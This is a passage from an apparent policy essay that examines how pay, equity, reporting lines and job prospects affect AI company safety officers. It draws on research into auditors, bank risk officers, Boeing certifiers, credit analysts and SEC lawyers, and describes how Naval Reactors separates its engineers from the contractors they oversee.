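| Anthropic | Jan Leike, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Todor Markov | 6 |
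| A firm of their own | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence, an AI company), Leopold Aschenbrenner (an investment fund) | 2 |
| A nonprofit | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Cullen O'Keefe (Institute for Law & AI) | 2 |
| Government | None | 0 |
| Not classified | Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Pavel Izmailov | 4 |

So at least six of the 14 joined another AI company, where stock makes up much of the pay. Counting Sutskever, who founded one, at least seven probably acquired new equity in an AI developer.

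Leaving was easy for the researchers. Leike announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May, 11 days after publicly criticising OpenAI. Sutskever's company raised $1 billion less than three months after he announced it. Schulman left Anthropic in early 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. It was his third AI company in about seven months. Lost wages for people like these are close to zero in the cost formula for blocking a release.

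The move also paid well. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024 and at $380 billion in February 2026, roughly 21 times as much. The value of each share rose by less because the company issued new shares. Someone who gave up unvested OpenAI stock to join Anthropic in 2024 still probably came out ahead, though nobody could have counted on that at the time.

This weakens Salib's conclusion that, given OpenAI's advantages as a place to do safety research, people who sincerely feared AI would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned the subject. He was right to reject the possibility that the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, since both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. But Leike was able to continue safety research on leading models at Anthropic. His resignation is good evidence that he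 thought the work would go better elsewhere, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety.

A good outside offer makes an officer less dependent on their employer, but not on the industry. The six who joined Anthropic gained a stake in the success of its models, including any whose safety they now have to judge. They also went to work for OpenAI's closest rival, so OpenAI can dismiss their criticism as competition. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in the AI boom, so even his fortune depends on the companies he used to worry about.

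The job market for safety researchers also depends heavily on one employer, Anthropic. In July, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) again reported that several former OpenAI staff had gone there. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic in January. If Anthropic stopped hiring people who had fallen out with OpenAI, a safety researcher's next job would look much less certain. Anthropic employees who fall out with the company already have fewer places to go.

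Skills also affect where people can go when they leave. Those who went to Anthropic could train and study large models, and every AI company wants more people who can. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to retain top researchers. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe worked on governance, and both went to nonprofits, which have no shares to offer. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but a safety officer sets thresholds and judges test results, which is at least as similar to their work as to Leike's.

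How soon a departing employee can join a rival also depends on location. California law voids noncompete agreements, so Leike could start at a rival within days. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was holding some staff there to noncompetes of up to a year. It paid them during that time, but a year is a long absence from a field that moves this fast.

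### The teams that came after

In May 2024 OpenAI named Madry, Schulman and Lilian Weng as its heads of preparedness, alignment science and safety systems. By the end of November all three had left those posts. Weng left the company that month and helped found Thinking Machines Lab.

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI readiness team when Brundage left in October 2024. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the mission alignment team, which it had created less than 18 months earlier. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo. Agarwal and Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor, left the same month. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

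Some of this was ordinary upheaval, as OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and replacing its head of revenue at about the same time. Anthropic lost people too. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described safety researchers at both companies publicly quitting within a week of each other in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic and said he might study poetry. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. Neither Sharma nor Coxon left for a better offer from a rival.

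The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shows how hard it can be to tell if a safety team still exists. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had the whole picture. If the leads for the separate risks all report to Jain, as OpenAI says, then Jain does have it, and works two levels below the chief research officer.

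## What pay and reporting lines do to gatekeepers in other fields

Fourteen departures from OpenAI can't show how often money or a boss changes a safety judgement. Auditors, bank risk officers, credit analysts and government lawyers have worked under similar pressures for much longer than AI safety officers, and economists have studied them in far larger numbers. The most useful studies measure whether gatekeepers' judgements changed after someone changed their pay or reporting lines.

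### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Under rules a court introduced in 1996, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants, most of them textile factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

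The old system had safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence over an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements and made up the numbers.

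Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

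Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the 240 plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne dust and soot, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 44 in every 100 readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported about 29 of those 44 as within it. Under the new arrangement, false passes fell to about 5 in every 100 readings.

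Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had, so the result can't be due to better auditors taking the new work. A company that appoints a safety officer with a reputation for integrity should still worry about the terms of the job.

Plants also cut their emissions by 28 per cent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator was unlikely to act severely on honest reports of small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases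 where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for instance if auditors and the colleges began to collude.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show which change produced most of the improvement, because every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes at once. Auditors no longer had to please the plants they audited, but they were also better paid and more likely to be caught lying.

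Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants. Four parts, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, which would have left about 30 plants in each group. Some combinations would also be pointless. An auditor who gets a raise but faces no checks can keep inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their work is checked.

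Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began for all the auditors at once, so something else that changed then could explain the jump. Auditors whom the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

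Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor any say over who audits whom. This shows that the regulator thought the reform worth keeping, but the statewide adoption did not test the reform again.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022), a newer study of the auditors who oversee town budgets in Italy, comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are appointed. Mayors used to effectively choose these auditors because they controlled a majority of the council. In December 2012, the interior ministry's local offices began drawing the names at random, while the auditors' duties and the national rules on their pay stayed the same.

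Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ran out. These terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with towns still waiting for one. Across 5,603 municipalities, the reform raised debt repayments by 9 per cent and budget surpluses by 8 per cent. Towns collected over 20 per cent more property tax, mostly by taxing property that had previously escaped it, and did not cut spending.

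Even this reform changed more than who appointed the auditors. It brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, about 60 per cent of the pool, and cut the share who got a second term from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. The study also measured the towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, so it is less direct evidence than the Gujarat experiment that auditors became more honest.

The loss of reappointment may itself have contributed to the improvement, which was larger in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Councils could not dismiss an auditor during a term without proving a serious failure, but auditors still seem to have gone easy on mayors who could renew their contracts. A rule against firing safety officers might also fall short if the chief executive still controls their next post.

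### Stock options and whistleblowing

No comparable experiment exists for equity. The best-known evidence comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), which studied whether companies that falsified their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options.

Companies usually falsify their accounts to raise the share price, so an employee with stock options loses money by reporting the fraud. A safety officer with equity may likewise lose money by blocking a release. In fraud cases, though, the company may have deliberately increased the option grant to discourage reporting.

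The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation for misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Fortune (2017) reported that these firms granted 14 per cent more options during the alleged misreporting than firms that were not accused, and cut their grants by 32 per cent once it stopped. The accused firms without a whistleblower had granted 78 per cent more options than those with one.

These are associations, and other explanations fit them. A company whose profits look spectacular might grant more options simply because it is hiring fast. Firms that rely heavily on options may also have accounts that few employees understand well enough to challenge. The sample also omits undiscovered frauds, where options might have silenced staff most effectively. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial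 and puzzling in several respects", which seems fair. The study makes it more plausible that equity discourages people from speaking up, but a company can't use the 78 per cent figure to predict how many more warnings it would hear if it halved its grants.

Economists also disagree about whether, in theory, owning stock makes staff more or less likely to report fraud. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a 2020 conference paper, presents the argument that staff who own stock should report fraud more readily because fraud caught early costs shareholders less. It then cites an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing.

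The word "unrestricted" may be important, because someone who can sell tomorrow gains by keeping quiet until the sale, while someone who must hold for two years has to consider whether the problem will come out before then. Long holding periods could therefore make a safety officer more careful about a slow-moving danger, but they also make it harder for the officer to afford to leave.

### Risk officers at banks

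A chief risk officer judges whether a bank's loans and trades could cause losses the bank can't survive. The job resembles an AI safety officer's because both involve giving advice that may stop one's own employer from making money.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied a sample of up to 372 US banks. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board performed better during the crisis of 2007 and 2008 than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The measures of performance included stock returns over the whole crisis.

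The study's obvious weakness is that the banks chose their own reporting lines. A cautious board might demand to hear from the risk officer directly and also refuse to buy risky mortgages. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the reporting line made no difference, so changing the line at a reckless bank might achieve nothing. The study also covers only one crisis. Kirschenmann (2011) discussed an early version in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* and noted that academic research had largely neglected the subject until then, so there was little earlier work to check the study against.

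*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) builds an index from hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised risk management. The index covers more than the reporting line. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid people and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. An active and experienced risk committee on the board also raised the score.

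Banks with a high score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk (exposure to rare but extreme losses). In their 2012 version, Ellul and Yerramilli extended the comparison to 1995 through 2010 and again found that a high score was followed by lower tail risk. This is stronger evidence than a comparison within one crisis, though well-run banks may still have been more likely to have powerful risk officers.

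Ellul and Yerramilli counted high pay as a source of strength for risk officers. A risk officer who earns almost as much as the chief executive probably has the standing to argue with them, and a trader will hesitate to ignore that officer. But their index combines pay with rank and does not separate cash from stock. It supports paying gatekeepers well, but gives no reason to pay them in stock. Regulators later wrote rules about the form of bankers' pay as well as the amount.

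A more recent study, *Risk governance*, looked at US bank holding companies after regulators had raised their expectations. Banks whose boards set explicit limits on risk performed better than banks whose boards did not, and their tail risk also differed. This gives some support for involving the board, but the study didn't test whom the risk officer should report to.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

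The closest match to a safety officer's position may be at Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, relies on some Boeing employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf, while Boeing continues to pay them.

After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on these employees (Fortune, 2024). Congress ordered an expert review in a 2020 law. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

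By then Boeing had reorganised the unit's management to protect its members from interference. The panel agreed that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But according to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the panel concluded that the new structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", particularly through salary and furlough ranking. A furlough ranking determines whom the company sends home first when work runs short.

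When a certifier delays an aircraft and then gets a low ranking, it is hard to prove that the ranking was retaliation, just as it is with a small annual equity award at an AI company. Colleagues will still notice, and that gives them a reason to hesitate when they find a fault.

The panel described opportunities for retaliation but did not estimate how often Boeing used them. It also had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how many certifiers softened a judgement because of their pay. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage staff to speak up, and accepted that there was "more work to do". The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

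### The next job

Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and they often leave rating agencies to work for firms they have rated. Barney Frank, a former congressman, told the Wall Street Journal that expecting such an analyst to be critical "goes against what we know about human nature".

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit rating analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs. The study compared the analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same firms. If two agencies normally agree about a company, and one becomes more generous shortly before its analyst moves there, the gap is a measure of inflation. Market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality also suggested that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

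The same analysts did not inflate the ratings of other firms they covered, so the bias appeared only where it could help them. The study can't show whether they were trading favours, because an analyst who sincerely admires a company may rate it too highly and also want to work there. It also leaves out analysts who inflated a company's rating but never got an offer.

Kempf's later research gives a more favourable picture of the revolving door. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) explains that, in theory, the prospect of a bank job could make analysts more lenient or more accurate, depending on whether banks hire them as a reward for leniency or for their skill. Kempf found that analysts who went on to investment banks were on average more accurate than others rating similar securities at the same time. They were no more accurate than other analysts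 on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten, meaning arranged and sold to investors.

ProMarket adds that their accuracy on those securities began to decline in their last year at the rating agency, Moody's. That fits what Cornaggia and colleagues found. Together the two studies suggest that outside opportunities improve most of an analyst's work but worsen a small, predictable part of it.

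Lawyers at the SEC face a similar choice. They bring cases against companies that misstate their accounts, and many later join private law firms that defend such companies. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) presents two competing hypotheses about how these lawyers respond. They might fight harder to show off their expertise, or ease off to please a future employer.

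A study covered 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 enforcement actions between 1990 and 2007. About a third of them left for private firms. The New York Times reported that the study found no evidence that these lawyers had produced weaker results.

The lawyers probably differ from the credit analysts because their new employers look for different things in a hire. A law firm sells its clients knowledge of how the SEC builds a case, so it has good reason to hire someone who built strong ones. A company that hires the analyst who rated it has less reason to want one who was tough. The lawyers' future employers had also usually advised the defendants rather than been defendants themselves, and might respect an opponent who beat them.

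The finding is limited because comparing lawyers who left the SEC with those who stayed can miss an effect that they share. A lawyer who stayed may have hoped for a private job just as much as one who left. Managers may also have given the most ambitious lawyers the strongest cases. In *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, Hayes (2015) examined how the study measured the lawyers' incentives and the toughness of enforcement, both of which are hard to observe directly. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) reviewed the research on SEC staff and called it inconclusive.

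### How honest people reach biased judgements

Most of these studies can't distinguish a gatekeeper who lies from one who sincerely makes a convenient mistake. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that sincere mistakes of this kind explain much of what went wrong in US auditing. They call this drift moral seduction.

A gatekeeper's standards can slip in small steps. Suppose a safety officer accepts a model's borderline test result because the margin of error is wide. The next model scores slightly worse, but the drop is no larger than the previous one, so the officer accepts it too. By the fourth model, the officer has approved a result they would have rejected at the start. Objecting now would also mean admitting that the earlier approvals were doubtful.

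In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased judgements. They compared what participants said publicly on behalf of an interested party with what they said privately, when they had a clear incentive to be objective. The bias appeared in both. If participants had merely been advocating for their side, their private answers should have been closer to the truth. However, an experiment lasting an hour or so can't reproduce years of work for one employer, or the training and reputation that might protect a professional from bias.

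This seems to conflict with Gujarat, where a bonus for accuracy apparently worked. The most likely explanation is that many Gujarat auditors knew their figures were false because they had never taken the measurements. Checks and bonuses can deter that kind of lying more easily than they can prevent drift.

Nelson, another accounting scholar, thought reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before overhauling it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used such arguments to protect its income. Nelson's call for more data was reasonable, because in 2006 nobody had run an experiment like the one in Gujarat. The later evidence from India and Italy mostly supports the reformers.

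Moore and colleagues also tried to explain why such conflicts survive after they become widely known. Public anger peaks after a scandal and then fades, while the people who profit from the old arrangement keep lobbying. When Congress reformed auditing in 2002, it did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former SEC chairmen had recommended it. In Italy, large municipalities regained the right in December 2019 to choose the head of their audit committee, seven years after random appointment began.

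### What carries over to an AI company

The Gujarat result applies best to outside evaluators whom an AI company selects and pays. An evaluator that depends on a few AI companies for work has the same reason as an auditor in Surat to become known for leniency. Random assignment would be harder to arrange, though, because few organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous abilities, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do roughly the same job.

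Checking a safety officer's work would be harder still. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare the two readings. Rerunning a test on the same AI model would likewise expose an invented or careless score. But a safety officer also has to judge whether the test was the right one and whether the risk is acceptable, and no later measurement can settle that unless something goes badly wrong. A bonus for accuracy could therefore reward careful testing but not good judgement about release.

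For an officer inside the company, the Italian auditors are a better guide. They advised the towns they monitored, worked with the same mayor for years, and had a lot of discretion, and a safety officer's job is similar in all three respects. The direction of the effect carries over, but its size doesn't, because no one can convert a 9 per cent rise in debt repayments into a number of safer releases.

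The stock options study is probably also right about the direction of the effect at AI companies, but these companies differ from its sample in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. OpenAI pays its staff far more in stock than most companies do, so the pressure to keep quiet should be greater. But false accounts are illegal and embarrassing to defend, while a risky release is usually lawful, so an AI safety officer can more easily conclude that there is nothing to report, with or without equity.

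The bank findings may not fully apply to AI companies. Aebi and colleagues judged banks' risk management partly by how shareholders fared. Reckless loans hurt a bank's shareholders, but an AI disaster could hurt mostly people who own no shares in the company. A board that cares only about shareholders might listen carefully to its safety officer about lawsuits and much less carefully about a small chance of a catastrophe. Reporting to the board should help more where some directors answer to a body with a wider purpose, such as OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Anthropic's trust, and where the officer can speak to them without management in the room.

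Boeing offers the most direct warning. It had already changed its reporting structure when the panel arrived, but the change left in place the power over salaries and furloughs. An AI company could likewise give its safety officer a direct line to the board while leaving next year's equity grant to an executive who wanted the last model released sooner. Boeing's certifiers also had the backing of the FAA, which had delegated its authority to them, whereas an AI safety officer decides for the company alone and has no such regulator that might question a pay cut.

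Evidence on the revolving door applies differently to company safety officers and outside evaluators. An officer at OpenAI who hopes to join Anthropic isn't judging Anthropic's models, so the officer has no rating to inflate for the future employer. If Anthropic values people who found real problems, the officer may even work harder, as the SEC lawyers perhaps did. The credit analysts' problem is more likely to arise at outside evaluators and government institutes, whose staff test models made by companies that might hire them. Such a person could do excellent work for years and still be a poor choice to test a company's model in the months before joining it.

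## How Naval Reactors separates its engineers from the contractors they oversee

Engineers at Naval Reactors also judge companies that may later want to hire them. But while they work at Naval Reactors, the government pays them, promotes them and funds their pensions, and the contractors have no say in these decisions.

### Who employs whom

The government owns the two laboratories that design the Navy's reactors, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York, but a contractor runs them. The contractor is Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor, according to a job advertisement from the Naval Nuclear Laboratory (2026), the joint name for these and related sites. The Department of Energy puts their combined staff at nearly 8,000 for Bettis and Knolls. Another contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the main parts of each propulsion plant from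 private manufacturers and checks their quality.

Two private shipyards, General Dynamics' Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls Industries' Newport News, build all the nuclear-powered ships. They share the repair and refuelling work with four Navy-owned yards. At those four yards, the reporting line separates the overseers from the people they oversee, since the government pays both. Naval Reactors' representatives answer to its director, not to the officer who runs the yard.

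Headquarters, at the Washington Navy Yard, has only about 500 people, most of them civilians and the rest naval officers. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the office and led it until 1982, had the officers wear civilian clothes so that a junior expert on materials could argue with a captain who knew less about the subject.

Engineers at Naval Reactors headquarters approve almost every detail of a plant's design and operating procedures. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn, a former engineer there, calls this "technical direction" and contrasts it with the looser "management oversight" that the Department of Energy gave its other contractors. The office wants its engineers to be as capable as the contractors' best people because, Krahn explains, it would otherwise depend too heavily on what the contractors proposed. Paying overseers separately does little good if they have to rely on the company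 they oversee to interpret its test results.

### Selection by interview

The Navy starts paying some future engineers while they are still at university. According to its recruiting page, *Naval Reactors Engineer*, selected students get more than $4,000 a month for up to 18 months before they graduate, plus a $15,000 bonus. A student could therefore receive over $87,000 before starting work.

Applicants have a technical phone interview and then travel to Washington, where three senior staff from different parts of the office question them separately, mostly on technical subjects. The director makes the final decision after another interview.

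A deputy manager from the early 1960s described the interview process for the U.S. Naval Institute. Three interviewers each wrote an assessment, and Rickover did not let them compare notes until he had received all three. One candidate was the son of a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which Rickover then answered to. The son asked the deputy manager not to tell Rickover who his father was, and Rickover approved him without knowing.

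That is one story from an admirer, but the procedure does make it hard for a contractor to place a friendly candidate. It also lets one person control who joins, much as a chief executive can choose a lenient safety officer. Rickover disliked candidates who gave the answers they thought he wanted and tried not to recruit them. He once accepted a young officer who had turned him down in person.

### Training and the authority to sign

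New engineers join as ensigns, the Navy's most junior officer rank, and commit to five years. They train for five weeks at an officers' school, nine weeks at headquarters and two weeks at a training reactor, then spend six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School and about three weeks at a shipyard.

The school belongs to the Bettis laboratory, and when Krahn attended, the laboratory's working engineers taught most of the courses. A contractor therefore trains the people who will later judge its work, which may influence what they consider normal. But the contractor doesn't decide who stays at Naval Reactors. Senior headquarters staff follow the junior engineers' progress and report on it to the director.

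The main promotion is to signature authority, which lets an engineer approve or reject proposals on the office's behalf. More senior engineers can sign for more important matters. Suppose a new signatory rejects a contractor's design for a coolant pump. The contractor can take the argument to the engineer's superiors, who may decide that the design was fine. But it can't cut the engineer's pay, hold back a bonus or move the engineer to another team.

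Engineers do depend on the office itself. Krahn describes the first two to five years as a trial period, after which the office does not ask weak performers to stay. An engineer who annoyed the director could have as much to fear as a safety officer who annoyed a chief executive. But later directors encouraged dissent. Frank Bowman, who ran the office from 1996 to 2004, was suspicious when his staff brought him an issue they all agreed on.

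Independence from the rest of the Navy could also hurt an officer's career. Naval engineering officers normally changed jobs every three or four years, and needed varied experience to win promotion. Rickover thought that was too short to master nuclear work, so he got his officers' postings extended, which ruined their chances of promotion. Some left the office, while others resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, whose promotions didn't depend on the Navy's boards.

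### Living beside the contractor

Some of the best engineers go on to run field offices at contractors' sites. In Krahn's time, they first spent one or two years as assistants at a site, where they took written and oral examinations. The head of that field office had to recommend them before headquarters would give them their own field office to run.

A 2025 advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, sought one such engineer to oversee the contractor running the laboratory near Pittsburgh and the supplier of nuclear fuel. The engineer would remain a federal employee and have to disclose personal finances on appointment and every year afterwards. At Knolls, the Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office's *General Engineer* advertisement likewise offers Navy civilian jobs at the contractor's laboratory.

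The representatives can stop work they consider unsafe. Under Bowman, if a representative had a training reactor shut down, it could not restart until the director agreed. Representatives seldom had to use their power to stop work, because contractors preferred to halt a doubtful job themselves before Naval Reactors did. Field staff also judged how honestly a contractor assessed its own work. A headquarters team that included the engineers who had written the requirements then checked both the work and the self-assessment.

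A resident engineer can still become friends with the contractor's staff, and after a few years may find it hard to stop a job run by a neighbour. Naval Reactors limits this risk by bringing its resident engineers home after a fixed time. Krahn wrote that these engineers could expect a senior management job at headquarters after a successful posting. Boeing's in-house certifiers, by contrast, depended on Boeing for their pay rises.

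### Pay and pensions

Government pay is public and mostly follows fixed scales. The military figures below come from the military payroll agency's pay tables (DFAS, *Basic Pay*, 2026) and exclude housing and food allowances. The civilian range comes from *NUCLEAR ENGINEER*, a Naval Sea Systems Command job advertisement that uses 2024 rates.

| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| New ensign | $49,802 |
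| Lieutenant with more than four years' service | $88,592 |
| Civilian nuclear engineer at headquarters (2024) | $139,395 to $191,900 |
| Four-star admiral, the director's rank | $227,999 |
| Engineer employed by the laboratory contractor | $86,100 to $134,600 |

The law caps the admiral's basic pay at the rate for Level II of the government's executive pay scale, which OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists as $228,000 a year. That is about two-fifths of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, excluding equity. The average OpenAI employee's stock pay for 2025 was more than six times the admiral's cap.

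Within the nuclear programme, the gap between public and private pay is much smaller. The contractor's advertised range is lower than the civilian one at headquarters, though the headquarters job is probably more senior. Naval Reactors can keep good engineers on government salaries partly because its contractors don't offer ordinary engineers fortunes. A government office overseeing AI companies would have to compete for staff with employers that pay far more.

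Pensions give engineers a reason to stay with the government. A civilian who retires at 62 after 30 years, with an average salary of $190,000 in their three highest-paid years, would get about $62,700 a year for life, on top of Social Security and a retirement savings plan. Civilians qualify for a basic pension after five years and keep what they have earned even if the government fires them for poor performance. They lose their pensions only for a few crimes, such as treason and espionage.

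Naval officers face a much harsher pension cliff, because they normally need 20 years' service to get a pension for life. At 2026 pay rates and under the rules for new recruits, a commander who left after 20 years would receive about $56,000 a year. A commander forced out by the Navy after 15 years would usually get no lifetime pension. The contractors have no influence over whether an officer loses the pension, but the Navy does, and it has an interest in keeping its ships at sea.

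### The director's eight years

President Reagan defined the director's position in Executive Order 12344, signed on 1 February 1982, the day after Rickover retired. The order calls for a director with experience of naval nuclear propulsion, who may be a civilian or a naval officer (Reagan Library, 1982). The director leads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and is responsible for research and construction as well as safety.

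The director of Naval Reactors serves an eight-year term. The secretaries of the Navy and of energy appoint the director with the president's approval, and can end or extend the term only if they both agree. A Navy secretary who is angry about a delayed submarine therefore can't remove the director alone. But both secretaries serve the same president, so the rule gives little protection against a president who wants the director gone.

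Within the Navy, the director reports to the chief of naval operations, its most senior officer, but may go directly to the Navy secretary. In the Energy Department, the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section has the director report to the energy secretary through the head of the nuclear security agency. The order also gives the director direct access to the energy secretary.

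Congress has protected this executive order, which a later president could otherwise cancel. A law of December 2025 moved the protection to a new section of the U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), which keeps the order in force "until changed by law". That makes the order more durable than anything an AI company has given its head of safety.

Most directors have served the full term. *History of Naval Reactors*, from an association of former staff, lists six past directors after Rickover, four of whom stayed for about eight years or more. Kinnaird McKee served six years, and John Richardson left after three, in 2015, to become chief of naval operations. By comparison, none of the three safety heads OpenAI named in May 2024 lasted seven months.

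Richardson's promotion shows that a director can still gain from pleasing the Navy's leaders. A director who hopes to run the Navy may not want a reputation for keeping ships in port. But no other director since 1982 has gone on to run the Navy, and the director already holds its highest peacetime rank, so few promotions remain.

### Shares, gifts and the next employer

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse or young child. If an engineer's husband owns $40,000 of General Dynamics stock, the engineer can't rule on Electric Boat's request to change a welding procedure. The couple can sell the shares, or the engineer can leave the decision to a colleague. In some cases the agency may grant a waiver.

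The rules let officials work on a matter if their family's holdings in all the listed companies directly involved total no more than $15,000. Diversified investment funds don't usually count. If a decision cut the value of a $15,000 holding by 5 per cent, the official would lose $750, while the safety officer in the earlier example, with $10 million of equity, would lose $500,000 from the same percentage fall.

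Another criminal law bars outsiders from adding to an official's salary for government work, so Fluor couldn't pay a resident engineer a bonus even for excellent inspections. Officials can accept gifts from a contractor worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year. Supervisors at headquarters must file a financial report within 30 days of appointment and attend ethics training within three months, according to Naval Sea Systems Command's *SUPV NUCLEAR ENGINEER* (2026), an August job advertisement. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

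The law also partly addresses the kind of bias that credit analysts showed towards their future employers. An official who starts discussing a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect its finances. The rule doesn't cover the year before those discussions, when the official may already be hoping for an offer.

After leaving, officials may never represent a company to the government on a contract or dispute in which they were substantially involved. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their authority in their last year. Retired three- and four-star officers may not lobby the Defense Department for two years. Some officials who managed or approved contracts worth over $10 million may not, for a year, take pay from the contractor.

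These cooling-off periods mostly restrict what former officials do, not who employs them. An engineer who inspected Knolls for four years could probably join Fluor soon afterwards and advise it, as long as someone else spoke to the government. The Navy promises Naval Reactors engineers "incredible post-service prospects" on its recruiting page.

### Rickover's gifts from General Dynamics

The most serious known breach of the separation involved Rickover himself. In 1984 Takis Veliotis, a former head of General Dynamics' Electric Boat division, alleged that the company had given Rickover gifts for years. Veliotis was a poor witness, since he had fled to Greece and was under indictment in a kickback case, but a Navy board found that General Dynamics had given Rickover gifts worth $67,628 over 16 years. They included diamond earrings and a jade pendant for his wife, and items that he passed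 on to politicians.

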